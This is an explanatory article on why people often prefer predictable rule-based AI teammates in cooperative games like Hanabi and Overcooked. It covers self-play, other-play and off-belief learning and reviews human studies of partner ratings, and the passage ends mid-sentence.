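# Why people often prefer predictable AI teammates to ones that score as well or better

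## The games, the partners and the two kinds of measure

In several experiments with cooperative games, people rated a consistent, rule-like AI partner above a machine-learned partner that earned the team as many points or more. In other experiments, the learned partner earned more points and also received higher ratings.

These experiments study human-AI teaming, or how people work alongside software that makes its own moves. Researchers in this field measure a team in two ways. The *team score* is the number of points the human and the AI earn together. The *teammate rating* is how the human judges the partner, either in a questionnaire or by choosing between partners. The rating does not always follow the score, even in a game where both players win or lose together. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared two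 partners and found that participants clearly preferred the rule-based one, although the scores did not differ significantly.

### Hanabi

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who share a single score. The experiments mostly use the two-player version. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The players try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Every card on a stack is worth a point, so a perfect game scores 25. The game is hard because each player holds five cards facing outwards and sees their partner's hand but never their own.

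On each turn a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. A hint names one colour or one rank and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches it. The rules allow no other talk. Each hint uses one of eight shared information tokens, and the team regains a token by discarding a card or finishing a stack. If a player plays a card out of order, the card goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives. The third mistake ends the game. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) notes that the published rules then award zero points, while much of the research credits the team with whatever it had stacked before failing. A team that reaches 17 and then loses its last life scores 0 under the published rules and 17 under the other method, so averages from different studies may not be comparable.

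Bard and colleagues calculate that a team has enough tokens for at most 29 hints in a game, and it must place 25 cards, each with a colour and a rank. Good players therefore make a hint convey more than its literal content. Suppose the yellow stack already has its 1, the red stack is empty, and Ben holds a yellow 1 and a red 1. Ana could tell him which of his cards are 1s, but the yellow 1 is now useless and he would not know which card it was. If she instead points to his only red card and says "red", she has literally told him only its colour. But Ben can ask himself why she used a token on it, conclude that the card must be playable, and play it.

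That works only if Ana and Ben both take a colour hint to mean "play this". This is a *convention*, a way of signalling that works because both partners expect it. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a learned agent with a different convention, which often uses a colour hint to tell its partner to *save* the card. If Ben read that agent's hint the way he reads Ana's, he would play a card he should have kept, and the team would lose a life.

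### Overcooked

The second game is based on Overcooked, a commercial video game about running a kitchen, and has no hidden cards. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built this simplified version for research in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks move around a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or interact with whatever is in front of them.

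Both cooks see everything and act at the same moment, so the difficulty lies in space and timing. Two cooks cannot stand on the same square. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) states that if both try to enter the same one, neither moves. In a narrow passage, a pair can stay stuck for as long as each keeps guessing wrong about who will give way. How much this matters depends on the kitchen's layout. Carroll and colleagues designed Cramped Room to make collisions likely. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a dish alone, and in Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter works better than carrying them around it.

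Misreading the partner's plan hurts the team even when nobody collides. In one example from the same work, the human stands close to the dishes and a finished soup, and the agent stands at a pot that still lacks an onion. Given the layout, the team would do best if the human fetched the onion and the agent served the soup, but the human goes for a dish. An agent that expects optimal play keeps walking to its own dish dispenser, so nobody adds the missing onion.

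### Self-play and the conventions it breeds

Most learned agents in these studies are trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives points, and shifts towards whatever earned more. The result is a *policy*, a mapping from situations to actions. Training takes millions of games, and the easy way to supply the other player is *self-play*, in which the agent trains with copies of itself. Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. Carroll and colleagues explain why that success does not carry over to teamwork. If an opponent makes a move that the program did not expect from a perfect player, the program benefits, but if a partner makes one, both do worse.

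A toy game from Hu and colleagues shows a second problem more clearly than Hanabi does. Two strangers each pick one of ten levers without talking, and if they pick the same lever, they score its value. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Two copies of an agent that train together soon agree on one of the 1-point levers and score 1 from then on. But if one of them is matched with a copy from a different training run, the two agree only one time in nine, for an expected 0.11 points, because each run settled on its lever by accident. The sensible choice for strangers is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out, but agents trained by self-play learn never to pull it.

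In Hanabi, the colours correspond to the levers. If a signalling code works, it works just as well with red and blue swapped, so training for a high score does not favour a version that an outsider would guess. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned to say "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card is playable, which no human would immediately understand. Researchers measure how private such codes are through *cross-play*, which means testing an agent with partners it did not train with. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with the same method, varying only the network design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their own training partners, but only 2.52 with each other. In one mismatched pair, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card" and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

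Their remedy, other-play, changes what training maximises. Write $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for the expected score when policy $\pi_1$ plays with policy $\pi_2$. Self-play looks for the pair with the highest $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. Other-play looks for the highest

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\right],$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged, such as a reshuffle of the colour names. A code in which "red" has a special meaning collapses when the partner's red may be anybody's blue, so training drops it. Combined with an extra training task, in which the agent guesses whether each of its own cards is playable, the method raised cross-play to 22.07 and left self-play at 24.06. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) borrows the trick to test language models on lever games: each player sees its own shuffled numbering, so that "lever 1" cannot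 serve as an obvious meeting point.

*Zero-shot coordination* means cooperating well with an unfamiliar partner from the first encounter. Under Hu and colleagues' strict definition, the designers may agree beforehand on a training method but not on a strategy, and the agents have no time to adjust once play begins. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that agents built for this setting avoid specialised conventions and fail with partners who rely on them. This matters for human partners because experienced Hanabi players rely on many such conventions.

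So tests with people are still necessary. Hu and colleagues ran a small test in which 20 members of a board-game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The teams averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Other-play clearly helped, but the teams still scored well below the 22 points that other-play agents earn with one another. Hu and colleagues did not ask the players which agent they liked better.

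### Rule-based, learned and adaptive

Being learned, being changeable and being hard to predict are separate properties of a partner, but discussions of these results tend to assume that a learned partner must be changeable and that a changeable one must be hard to predict.

The first concerns where the behaviour comes from. A *rule-based agent* follows rules that people wrote. SmartBot, the rule-based partner in the 2021 comparison, is a Hanabi program whose rules encode common human conventions. A *learned agent* gets its behaviour from training. The two kinds are less separate than they sound. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule-based agent called Piers, derived from human play, and a learned agent called Rainbow, which learned the game by playing with Piers.

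An *adaptive* agent changes what it does in response to the particular partner it is playing with. Reacting to the game itself, such as the cards on the table or the pot on the stove, doesn't count, because any competent agent does that. A fair test is to put the agent in the same situation with two partners who have behaved differently up to that point, and see whether it acts differently.

Many learned agents fail that test. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, trained an Overcooked agent in self-play and then froze it, so it learned nothing during the 20 rounds that people played with it. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a worse case, in a version of the game that has tomatoes as well as onions. The agent had trained with a varied pool of other programs, a method known as fictitious co-play. Its human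 partner wanted to make tomato soup, but the agent kept adding onions, and the mixed soups were worth nothing.

An agent can be quite responsive to its partner without any training. One of the partners that Carroll and colleagues built is a planner, which searches for the best joint plan for both cooks, carries out only the first step, looks at what the other cook did, and then plans again from scratch. But it does not fully adapt, because each new plan assumes an ideal partner, however often the real one has done something else. A programmer could add that adaptation by hand, with a rule such as "if the partner has ignored two colour hints, give rank hints", and the agent would then be both rule-based and adaptive.

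Some learned agents do adapt. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tested one with 119 participants. Teams with this agent scored higher than teams with either of the two comparison agents, and participants rated it above one of them for trust and for fluency, meaning how smoothly the two players' actions fit together.

The purest example of an unpredictable agent in this literature is rule-based. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) includes RandomBot as a boundary case. RandomBot's only rule is to choose any legal move at random. The other-play agent in the lever game always pulls the 0.9 lever, although its behavior comes entirely from training.

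### Predictability, legibility, interpretability and trust

*Predictability* is how well a partner can anticipate the agent's next action in a given situation. *Legibility* is how well a partner can infer the agent's goal or intention from its actions. In everyday speech the two words are close to synonyms. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, showed that they describe inferences in opposite directions. With predictability the observer knows the goal and anticipates the movement, so a predictable movement is one for which

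$$P(\text{movement} \mid \text{goal})$$

is high. With legibility the observer sees the movement and works out the goal, so a legible movement is one for which

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{movement})$$

is high.

When a robot arm reaches for the right-hand cup of two that stand close together, a person who knows the target expects the hand to go more or less straight there. But for the first half of a straight reach, someone who doesn't know the target can't tell which cup the hand is heading for. If the arm swings wide to the right instead, it reveals the target almost at once, though the path looks odd to someone who already knew the target.

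As an invented example, suppose an arm going for the right-hand cup starts straight ahead 80 per cent of the time and swings wide to the right 10 per cent of the time, while for the left-hand cup the figures are 70 and 1 per cent. If the observer has no prior reason to favour either cup, Bayes' rule gives the right-hand cup a probability of $0.8/(0.8+0.7)$, or 53 per cent, after a straight start and $0.1/(0.1+0.01)$, or 91 per cent, after a wide swing. When the arm is going for the right-hand cup, a straight start is eight times as likely as a wide swing, but it barely helps the observer identify the goal. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues supported the claim that the two properties can conflict. In a later journal article, Dragan and Srinivasa derived ways to plan a robot's path for one or the other and tested them on novice users.

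The same split appears in every Hanabi hint. Ana's hint is predictable if Ben, knowing that she wanted him to play his red 1, could have guessed which hint she would give. It is legible if he can tell what she wants when he hears "red", which is what he needs when choosing a card. In Overcooked, predictability matters more, because a cook in a tight corridor needs to know which square the other will step into next, more than why.

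*Interpretability* is how well a person can understand the rule or reason behind the agent's behaviour. Anybody can understand RandomBot's rule completely and still have no idea what it will do next. Conversely, after enough rounds a player may know exactly when a partner will discard without knowing why.

*Trust*, unlike the other three, is an attitude of the human. Most of this work uses John Lee and Katrina See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. A Hanabi player who is about to play an unseen card because of a hint is both uncertain and vulnerable. Trust can also be misplaced. Siu and colleagues use the term calibration for how well a person's trust matches what the agent can do. A high trust rating does not show that the trust is well calibrated.

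### How researchers collect scores and ratings

The team score seems to be the easier of the two measures. It is the final count out of 25 in Hanabi, and the points earned or dishes served within a time limit (400 steps in the original study) in Overcooked. Luck matters a good deal in Hanabi, where some deals are unwinnable, so Hu and colleagues gave the same deck to two people, each playing with a different agent. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an Overcooked study with 25 people, provides useful reference points by plotting its team scores against the average for a human cooking alone and the average with an expert human partner.

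A team score doesn't show who did the work. In McDonald and Gonzalez's experiment, scores with the frozen agent stayed flat over 20 rounds, while pairs of humans improved steadily. They attribute the flat scores to the agent's ability to do most of the cooking alone, which hid whatever the person was learning. Two teams with equal scores may have worked together very differently, and the human player will have noticed the difference.

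Ratings mostly come from agreement scales. In the 2021 Hanabi experiment, participants responded to twelve statements after every game, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some statements are positive ("I understand the agent's intentions") and some negative ("I do not trust the agent"), which makes it harder to give every statement the same answer. In their 2025 study, Siu and colleagues asked eight questions after each block of four games and added up six of the answers into a teamwork rating from 0 to 35. Attig and colleagues built two longer questionnaires with six-point answers. Their Perceived Cooperativity Scale covers how capable and cooperative the partner seemed within one stretch of play, and their Teaming Perception Scale covers the sense of having been a team, including the person's own contribution. A separate nine-item scale measures whether the system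 seemed transparent, understandable and predictable, but one cooperativity item closely mirrors the predictability questions.

The labels on such scales may not match what the items measure. The 2021 study measured predictability with the statement "The agent is not a reliable teammate". A partner that throws away its best card every turn is predictable but unreliable, so answers to that item partly reflect the agent's skill. The 2025 questionnaire uses "The bot is predictable" instead. The 2021 study also lists "The agent does not understand my intentions" under legibility, but that statement concerns how well the agent reads the human, while legibility as defined above is how well the human reads the agent.

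Other measures have participants compare partners. In a *forced choice*, the participant must pick one of two partners and cannot declare a tie. Both Hanabi studies use a softer form, a seven-point scale that runs from one agent to the other, with questions such as which agent the participant preferred playing with and which they trusted more. A *ranking* puts several partners in order, which takes less effort than comparing every pair when there are many. Participants in *CooT* (2025), an Overcooked study, met seven agents in every layout, which would make 21 pairs. Comparisons avoid the problem that some people often give sixes while others never go above a four, but they don't show the size of the difference. A partner that comes first in every ranking may be liked much more than the runner-up or only slightly more, and it's possible that nobody liked either of them very much.

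All of these come after the game, when participants already know the final score, which may colour their answers. To catch reactions during play, Siu and colleagues added a button to the 2025 interface labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable". They told participants that clicking it would not change the partner's behaviour, and they deliberately did not define a questionable move or give an example.

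## Hanabi in 2021: a rule-based and a learned partner with similar scores

In a 2021 experiment at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Siu and colleagues had 29 people play Hanabi with each of two existing programs, the rule-based SmartBot and a learned agent trained by other-play. They found no clear difference in score, but people preferred SmartBot, in some cases after scoring far more points with the learned agent. The researchers had expected people to score more points with the learned agent and to like it better.

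### How SmartBot plays

SmartBot is one of several Hanabi bots by the programmer Arthur O'Dwyer. His simpler bots hint about playable cards, and more elaborate ones also warn the partner about valuable cards and draw inferences. SmartBot also tracks public knowledge, which is what both players can work out about a card. Bard and colleagues explain that this lets SmartBot identify cards it knows are safe to play when its partner can't tell that it knows. It plays these cards first so that the partner doesn't waste a hint on them.

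Suppose the white, blue and green stacks are complete, the red stack has reached 4 and the yellow stack has reached 2. SmartBot has received a hint that one of its cards is a 5. Based on public knowledge alone, the card could be the red 5, which is playable, or the yellow 5, which is not. But SmartBot can see the yellow 5 in its partner's hand, and the deck has only one, so its own card must be the red 5. The partner can't see their own yellow 5, so they don't know that SmartBot has enough information. They might expect to have to spend a token on saying "red", but SmartBot plays the card without that hint.

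SmartBot's inferences from its partner's moves are sound only if the partner also plays by SmartBot's rules. If a person gives a hint for some other reason, the program can draw a false conclusion. Bard and colleagues note that it can even rule out every possible identity for one of its own cards. Its rules don't help it work out what kind of partner it has. In two-player games with a copy of itself, SmartBot averages 22.99 points and gets a perfect score about 30 per cent of the time.

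### What other-play trains for

Other-play trains an agent to score well when its partner's colour names may have been shuffled. Hanabi has five colours, so there are $5! = 120$ possible shuffles, counting the one that changes nothing. If $\Phi$ is the set of them, the score that training maximises for a pair of policies $\pi = (\pi_1, \pi_2)$ is the average

$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \frac{1}{120}\sum_{\phi \in \Phi} J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2)).$$

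In one possible code, the colour of a hint tells the partner which card to play: red for the first card, yellow for the second, and so on. If the five colours are randomly shuffled, a given colour stays in place in only 24 of the 120 possible orders, so the partner would play the intended card one time in five. A convention like "play the card I pointed to" works in all 120.

Hu and colleagues prove that the same average also describes a meeting between strangers. Relabelling both players in the same way leaves their score unchanged, so we can apply an extra random relabelling $\phi_1$ to both of them. The second player has then gone through two random shuffles in a row. The combined shuffle, $\phi_2$, is still uniformly random and is independent of $\phi_1$, which gives

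$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2 \sim \Phi}\left[J(\phi_1(\pi_1), \phi_2(\pi_2))\right].$$

The right-hand side is the expected score of two players who share a strategy but each make its arbitrary colour choices independently. In practice, the training program gives each copy of the agent its own random colour names at the start of every game and otherwise trains it as usual.

Shuffling the colours doesn't rule out every private code. If a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card", shuffling makes no difference, and Hu and colleagues found an other-play agent that used this code. (Siu and colleagues cite it as a signal to *discard* the fifth card.) That agent had trained without the extra task of guessing which of its cards were playable, but the agent in the Lincoln Laboratory experiment had trained with it, so it may not have used the same code.

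Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show that the problem is general. Several policies can reach the highest value of the other-play objective and still be incompatible with each other, and other-play has no consistent way of choosing between them. People are an even harder case because other-play assumes a partner that was also optimised for playing with strangers, while human players, as Siu and colleagues point out, commonly agree on conventions before a game and review their mistakes afterwards.

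### Why the researchers expected the learned agent to win

The other-play agent still looked like the better choice in 2021. It had the best published score with unfamiliar AI partners, and its training objective was designed for playing with them. With people, it had averaged 15.8 points in a small test by Hu and colleagues, while two rule-based agents had averaged about 15 in experiments with hundreds of participants.

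By contrast, Siu and colleagues found no earlier work that had tested SmartBot with people or with other programs. Bard and colleagues had tried early on to pair it with learned agents, but SmartBot crashed every time because the agents made moves that its rules treated as impossible. Simple fixes stopped the crashes, but the teams then scored zero.

Ross Allen, one of the researchers, told MIT Lincoln Laboratory's news office that the team also expected people to prefer the learned agent, since people generally like something better if they do well with it. This reasoning depended on people scoring higher with the learned agent, so it gave no reason to expect a preference either way if the scores were equal.

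### The experiment

The 29 adults took part by video call, in sessions lasting 1.5 to 2.5 hours. After a practice game, each played three games with one agent and three with the other. The researchers did not tell participants which agent they were playing with, and varied the order across participants so that practice would not favour either agent. Everyone received a $10 gift card and the highest scorer received another $50, which gave participants some reason to care about points.

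Participants rated twelve statements after every game. At the end, they answered eight questions comparing the two agents: which one they preferred, trusted more, understood more and felt better understood by, and which one was the better Hanabi player, was more reliable, understood the game better and caused them more mental work. They also filled in a standard workload questionnaire after each set of three games, but the paper omits those results for lack of space.

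Siu and colleagues used random decks to cover a wider range of games than Hu and colleagues, who they believed had used only two decks. (Hu and colleagues in fact report 20 comparisons, each on its own deck.) Random decks give more variety, but they also add luck to every comparison between the agents, because a participant could get three easy deals with one agent and three hard ones with the other.

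### Scores and ratings

Agent type had no detectable effect on the score ($p = 0.709$). If the two agents were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 71 per cent of the time. Scores rose from the first set of games to the second ($p = 0.009$). Neither program learned during the session, so the improvement probably came from the human players, which is also how Siu and colleagues interpret it.

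In the final questions, participants favoured SmartBot on everything except mental workload, on which they were split. All seven preferences remained statistically significant after a correction for running several tests. Participants named SmartBot as the better Hanabi player, although the scores did not support this.

According to participants' comments, playing with the other-play agent was often less work because they had given up on it, so the split on workload doesn't seem to count in its favour. One participant gave it several hints, which it ignored, and said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". The same person later said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is".

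The ratings after individual games were less one-sided. Overall, participants reported better teamwork and more comfort with SmartBot, but there was no significant overall difference between the agents on the statements about trust, reliability and poor play. Participants only clearly favoured SmartBot on trust and reliability when they had to compare the two agents at the end. A direct comparison may pick up small differences that ratings of single games miss, or a few memorable bad moves may have influenced the final answers.

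Participants agreed slightly more with "The team is playing well" and "This game went well" when the score was higher, with correlations of about 0.28 for both. Their ratings of how well they themselves were playing, and of how poorly the agent was playing, did not correlate significantly with the score.

### High scores with the partner they rejected

Nobody got a perfect 25 with the other-play agent, but three participants scored 24 with it, one of them twice. When asked which agent they preferred, all three chose the strongest answer in favour of SmartBot. The participant with the highest total over all six games also preferred SmartBot, but chose the second-strongest answer. The table gives these participants' totals over three games with each agent, out of a possible 75.

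| Participant | Played first with | Points with other-play | Points with SmartBot | Preference (7 = strongly SmartBot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Other-play | 70 | 35 | 7 |
| 19 | SmartBot | 68 | 48 | 7 |
| 6 | Other-play | 57 | 28 | 7 |
| 2 | Other-play | 68 | 54 | 6 |

Participant 20 scored 70 points in three games with the other-play agent, an average of more than 23, but averaged fewer than 12 with SmartBot. No game with the other-play agent ended above 24, so this person must have scored at least 22 in each one, which a single lucky deal can't explain. Practice doesn't explain the gap either, because three of the four played with SmartBot second, when they had more experience of the game.

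These four people are not a random sample, though, because Siu and colleagues singled them out for their high scores. Of the five participants in the whole group with the largest differences between their two totals, four did better with the other-play agent, but the largest difference, 57 points, was in SmartBot's favour. The four cases show that some people can score twice as many points with one agent and still strongly prefer the other, but they don't show that the other-play agent was the stronger partner overall.

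It is less clear why players preferred SmartBot. The partner accused of ignoring hints may have misunderstood its human teammate, or it may have understood the hint and thrown the card away for a good reason. Whatever the other-play agent did to annoy Participant 20, it can't have lost the team more than three points in any one game. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that strange or seemingly illogical moves damaged trust the most, especially when players couldn't see any immediate benefit. One participant called SmartBot dumb but workable, and said the learned agent seemed to know the rules but made moves that didn't fit with what a team looks like.

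### Experts and novices

The dislike of the other-play agent came mainly from people who considered themselves experienced. Siu and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with the statement "I am experienced in Hanabi", and counted the 19 who answered 6 or 7 as experts and the other 10 as novices. The novices rated the two agents about the same after each game. The experts rated the other-play agent much lower than the novices did on five statements about how well the team was playing, teamwork, comfort, and how well player and agent understood each other. The two groups' ratings of SmartBot did not differ significantly.

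The researchers explain this with psychologist Gary Klein's model of *recognition-primed decision-making*. According to Klein, experts facing an uncertain situation usually recognise it as a familiar type instead of working through all the options, which saves them most of the mental effort. An experienced Hanabi player may immediately read a colour hint as "play this card". If the partner uses colour hints for something else, the expert's knowledge becomes useless or even harmful, while a novice has fewer expectations for the partner to violate.

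That account is plausible, but the study supports it only weakly. If experts value familiar play, they should also have liked SmartBot more than novices did, since its rules encode common human conventions, but there was no sign of that. Siu and colleagues also point out that more experienced players scored significantly higher with SmartBot but not with the other-play agent. But the correlations between experience and score were 0.25 and 0.19, and with fewer than 90 games per agent, a gap that small could easily be chance. Experts may also just be better at spotting bad moves, and the experiment didn't test whether the moves they disliked were bad or merely unfamiliar.

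The split also needs some caution. The researchers counted people who answered 5 on the seven-point scale as novices, even though that answer meant they mildly agreed that they were experienced. Ten people are too few to show that novices have no preference. The follow-up tests between the two groups also appear to treat the 87 ratings of each agent as independent, although each person supplied three of them, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The main analysis allowed for repeated ratings by the same person and also found that opinions of the two agents depended on experience, so the pattern probably isn't an artefact, but its size is much less certain.

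Ho Chit Siu and colleagues consider the expert reaction important because experts are likely to be the first to use such systems in real work. Siu gave the news office the example of a missile-defence assistant, whose users might have 25 years of experience. In their paper, the researchers warn against generalising beyond Hanabi, where players depend on each other unusually closely and can communicate only through hints.

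Allen also predicted that people would come to trust the learned agent if it could explain its moves after the game, even if its decisions stayed the same. This experiment did not test that. Such explanations would make the agent more interpretable but would not necessarily help a player anticipate its next move.

### Did all 29 participants prefer SmartBot?

The paper reports that participants, on average, showed a significant preference for SmartBot, the rule-based agent, on every comparative question except the one on workload. It doesn't claim that every participant preferred SmartBot, although MIT Lincoln Laboratory's news story states that "all 29 participants" reported a clear preference for it.

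The average can clearly favour SmartBot even if some participants don't. If 22 of the 29 participants had answered 6 on the seven-point scale and the other seven had answered 3, a mild preference for the other-play agent, the average would be 5.3, well above the neutral 4. The kind of test that Siu and colleagues used would give $p < 0.001$, even though about a quarter of the group would have preferred the other-play agent.

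The appendix doesn't settle the matter, because its chart of individual participants shows their scores, not their preferences. The text of the paper gives individual answers for only the four people in the table above, all of whom preferred SmartBot. The laboratory may have based its statement on the full survey data, and the statement could well be true, but the paper supports only the weaker claim that participants preferred SmartBot on average.

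### Two agents standing in for two classes

The paper's argument depends on the two agents having similar scores, but a high $p$-value means only that the experiment failed to detect a difference. Siu and colleagues report no test of whether the scores are practically equal. For that, they would have to choose the largest difference they are willing to ignore and show that the data rule out anything larger.

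Hu and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how large a score difference the experiment could have missed. Their 20 human games with an other-play agent had a standard error of 1.23 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 5.5 points between games. If scores at Lincoln Laboratory varied by the same amount, 87 games with each agent would give the difference in average score to within about 1.6 points. The real margin was probably wider, because ten of the 29 participants had totals that differed by 17 points or more between the agents, and a standard deviation of 5.5 points would normally produce fewer such participants. Either agent could therefore have been a point or two better per game without the experiment detecting it. The experiment would very likely have detected a gap as large as the 6.6 points between Hu and colleagues' other-play and self-play agents.

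These two programs are also weak evidence about rule-based and learned agents in general. SmartBot and the other-play agent differ in where their behaviour came from, which conventions they use, and how closely those conventions match human ones. Any of these differences could have caused the preference. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) describes a learned Hanabi agent that trained with a model of human decisions instead of copies of itself. People might have reacted differently to an agent like that, and they might have disliked a rule-based agent with odd rules.

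Neither agent adjusts to its partner's habits, so the experiment also didn't compare a consistent partner with an adaptive one. An other-play agent learns a fixed policy by training with relabelled versions of itself, which gives it no practice at adjusting to people with different habits. If participants found the learned agent unpredictable, it was probably because they didn't know its conventions and had little time to learn them in three games.

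In 2025, Siu and colleagues ran a follow-up study with 241 players and correlated the players' preferences with properties of the agents that can be measured without human players.

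## Hanabi in 2025: which properties of an agent predict its ratings

The follow-up by Siu and colleagues compared eight agents instead of two, enough to look for properties that go with high ratings. Agents trained with off-belief learning were among the best rated. SmartBot and the other-play agent received similar ratings this time.

According to the paper's summary, three properties of an agent predict preferences better than the human-AI team's score does: how varied its actions are, how often it makes moves that are inferior by the logic of the game, and how well it plays with other AI agents. Part of that claim depends on a single agent, RandomBot, which plays random moves.

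### Two agents per player

Each of the 241 participants played four games with one agent and four with another. The eight agents included RandomBot, SmartBot, an other-play agent and off-belief agents of levels 1, 2 and 4. If the researchers assigned the agents evenly, about 60 people rated each one, but only eight or nine played with any particular pair, because eight agents make 28 possible pairs.

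The main outcome was the teamwork rating, the sum of six questionnaire answers. (The paper gives its range as 0 to 35, but six answers on the same scale can't produce exactly that range, so there is an error somewhere. It doesn't affect the correlations, which don't depend on where a scale begins and ends.) The button for questionable moves gives more specific information than the questionnaire, because a click refers to one move while a rating covers four games. But a player might click either because the move was bad or because they didn't understand it.

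### How off-belief learning works

A Hanabi player has to judge what the partner's earlier moves reveal about the hidden cards and what both players will do next. In self-play, an agent learns both from the same partner at the same time, which is how private codes arise. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) separates the two judgements. Its agent interprets all past moves as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had made them, but plans as if everyone will follow the policy being trained, $\pi_1$, from then on.

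Write $h$ for everything a player has seen so far, and $g$ for a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards. Let $P_0(g \mid h)$ be the probability of that history if everyone had followed $\pi_0$ up to now, and $W_1(g)$ the points the team can expect from there if everyone follows $\pi_1$. The value of the player's position is then

$$\text{value}(h) = \sum_{g} P_0(g \mid h)\, W_1(g).$$

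At level 1, $\pi_0$ makes random legal moves. If Ana had picked her hint at random, "red" would tell Ben that the card is red and almost nothing else. A level-1 agent in Ben's seat therefore doesn't treat the hint as a request to play the card. It waits until the hints and the visible cards make the play safe enough. It still gives useful hints, because it expects its partner to use the literal information well later.

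In training, a separate network first learns from games of random play to guess a player's hidden hand. Whenever the agent tries a move, the training program draws a substitute hand from that network, plays the next few moves with it, and rewards the agent for the points that follow. A private code can't help the agent score, because even if the partner said "red" because the first card was playable, the substitute hand is unrelated to that reason.

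Hu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a toy game. One player sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and the other can guess, gaining 10 points if right and losing 10 if wrong. The first player can signal with a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that the partner sees the pet, or end the game and gain 1 point. Agents trained by self-play use the light, but separately trained agents disagree about half the time on what it means, and then lose 10 points. Level-1 off-belief agents remove the barrier and earn a net 5 points with every partner. An agent trained to expect random moves in the future as well as the past ends the game, because a random guesser would waste the information.

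Level 2 repeats the procedure with the level-1 policy as the new $\pi_0$. A level-1 partner gives hints to help, so a hinted card is now more likely to be useful. Passing up a move that looks good is also informative, because the partner may have seen a reason against it. Levels 3 and 4 each build on the level below in the same way.

In theory, for a fixed amount of randomness in the choice of moves, each starting policy leads to exactly one result, so separate training runs should produce compatible agents. In practice, the agents are nearly compatible. Level-1 agents average 20.92 points with copies of themselves and 20.85 with agents from other runs, and level-4 agents average 24.10 and 23.76. Other-play agents with the same kind of network average 24.14 and 21.77. The difference between the methods is larger when the agents play with a program that imitates human players. Level-1, level-2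 and level-4 agents then average 13.56, 16.03 and 16.76 points, while other-play agents average 8.55.

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) provides a way to see how the levels differ in play. For every card played, it calculates the probability of failure from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, and compares it with how often such plays actually fail. If they fail much less often than the literal content predicts, the partner's choice of hints must have carried extra information.

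| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| Off-belief level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% |
| Off-belief level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| Pairs of humans | 31.4% | 5.3% |

The human games come from an online platform whose community teaches its conventions, so the last row doesn't describe casual players. Among the agents, most of the change seems to come from one familiar convention, treating a colour hint as a sign that the card is playable. Fukushima and Puphal (2026) find in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* that agents at higher levels do this increasingly often.

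All three off-belief agents in the 2025 study are learned, and none of them changes its policy during play. Their good ratings therefore count against the idea that people dislike partners simply because they are learned. To play with level 1, a partner needs to know little more than the rules of the game, and level 4 learns a convention in training that SmartBot's programmer could have written down.

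### The metrics and their correlations

Siu and colleagues used three kinds of metrics. Performance metrics are an agent's scores with people or with other programs. Information-theoretic metrics describe how varied an agent's moves are and how closely they are tied to the partner's moves. Game-theoretic metrics count moves that a player could reject by logic alone. The table shows how four of the metrics correlate with the teamwork rating.

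| Metric | All eight agents | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Human-AI team score | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Instantaneous coordination | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Inter-algorithm cross-play | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Discarding a known playable card | −0.45 | −0.20 |

People who scored more tended to rate their partner higher, but the team score explains only a small share of the variation in ratings. That share, the square of the correlation, is about 12 per cent with RandomBot included and 4 per cent without it.

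*Inter-algorithm cross-play* is an agent's average score with agents trained by other methods. It is a harder test than playing with agents from other runs of the same method. The other-play agents, for example, average 21.77 with each other but only 4.05 with an agent that Hu and colleagues steered towards colour hints early in its training.

*Instantaneous coordination* measures how much an agent's move reveals about its partner's next one. If $A$ is the agent's move and $B$ is the partner's reply, it is the mutual information

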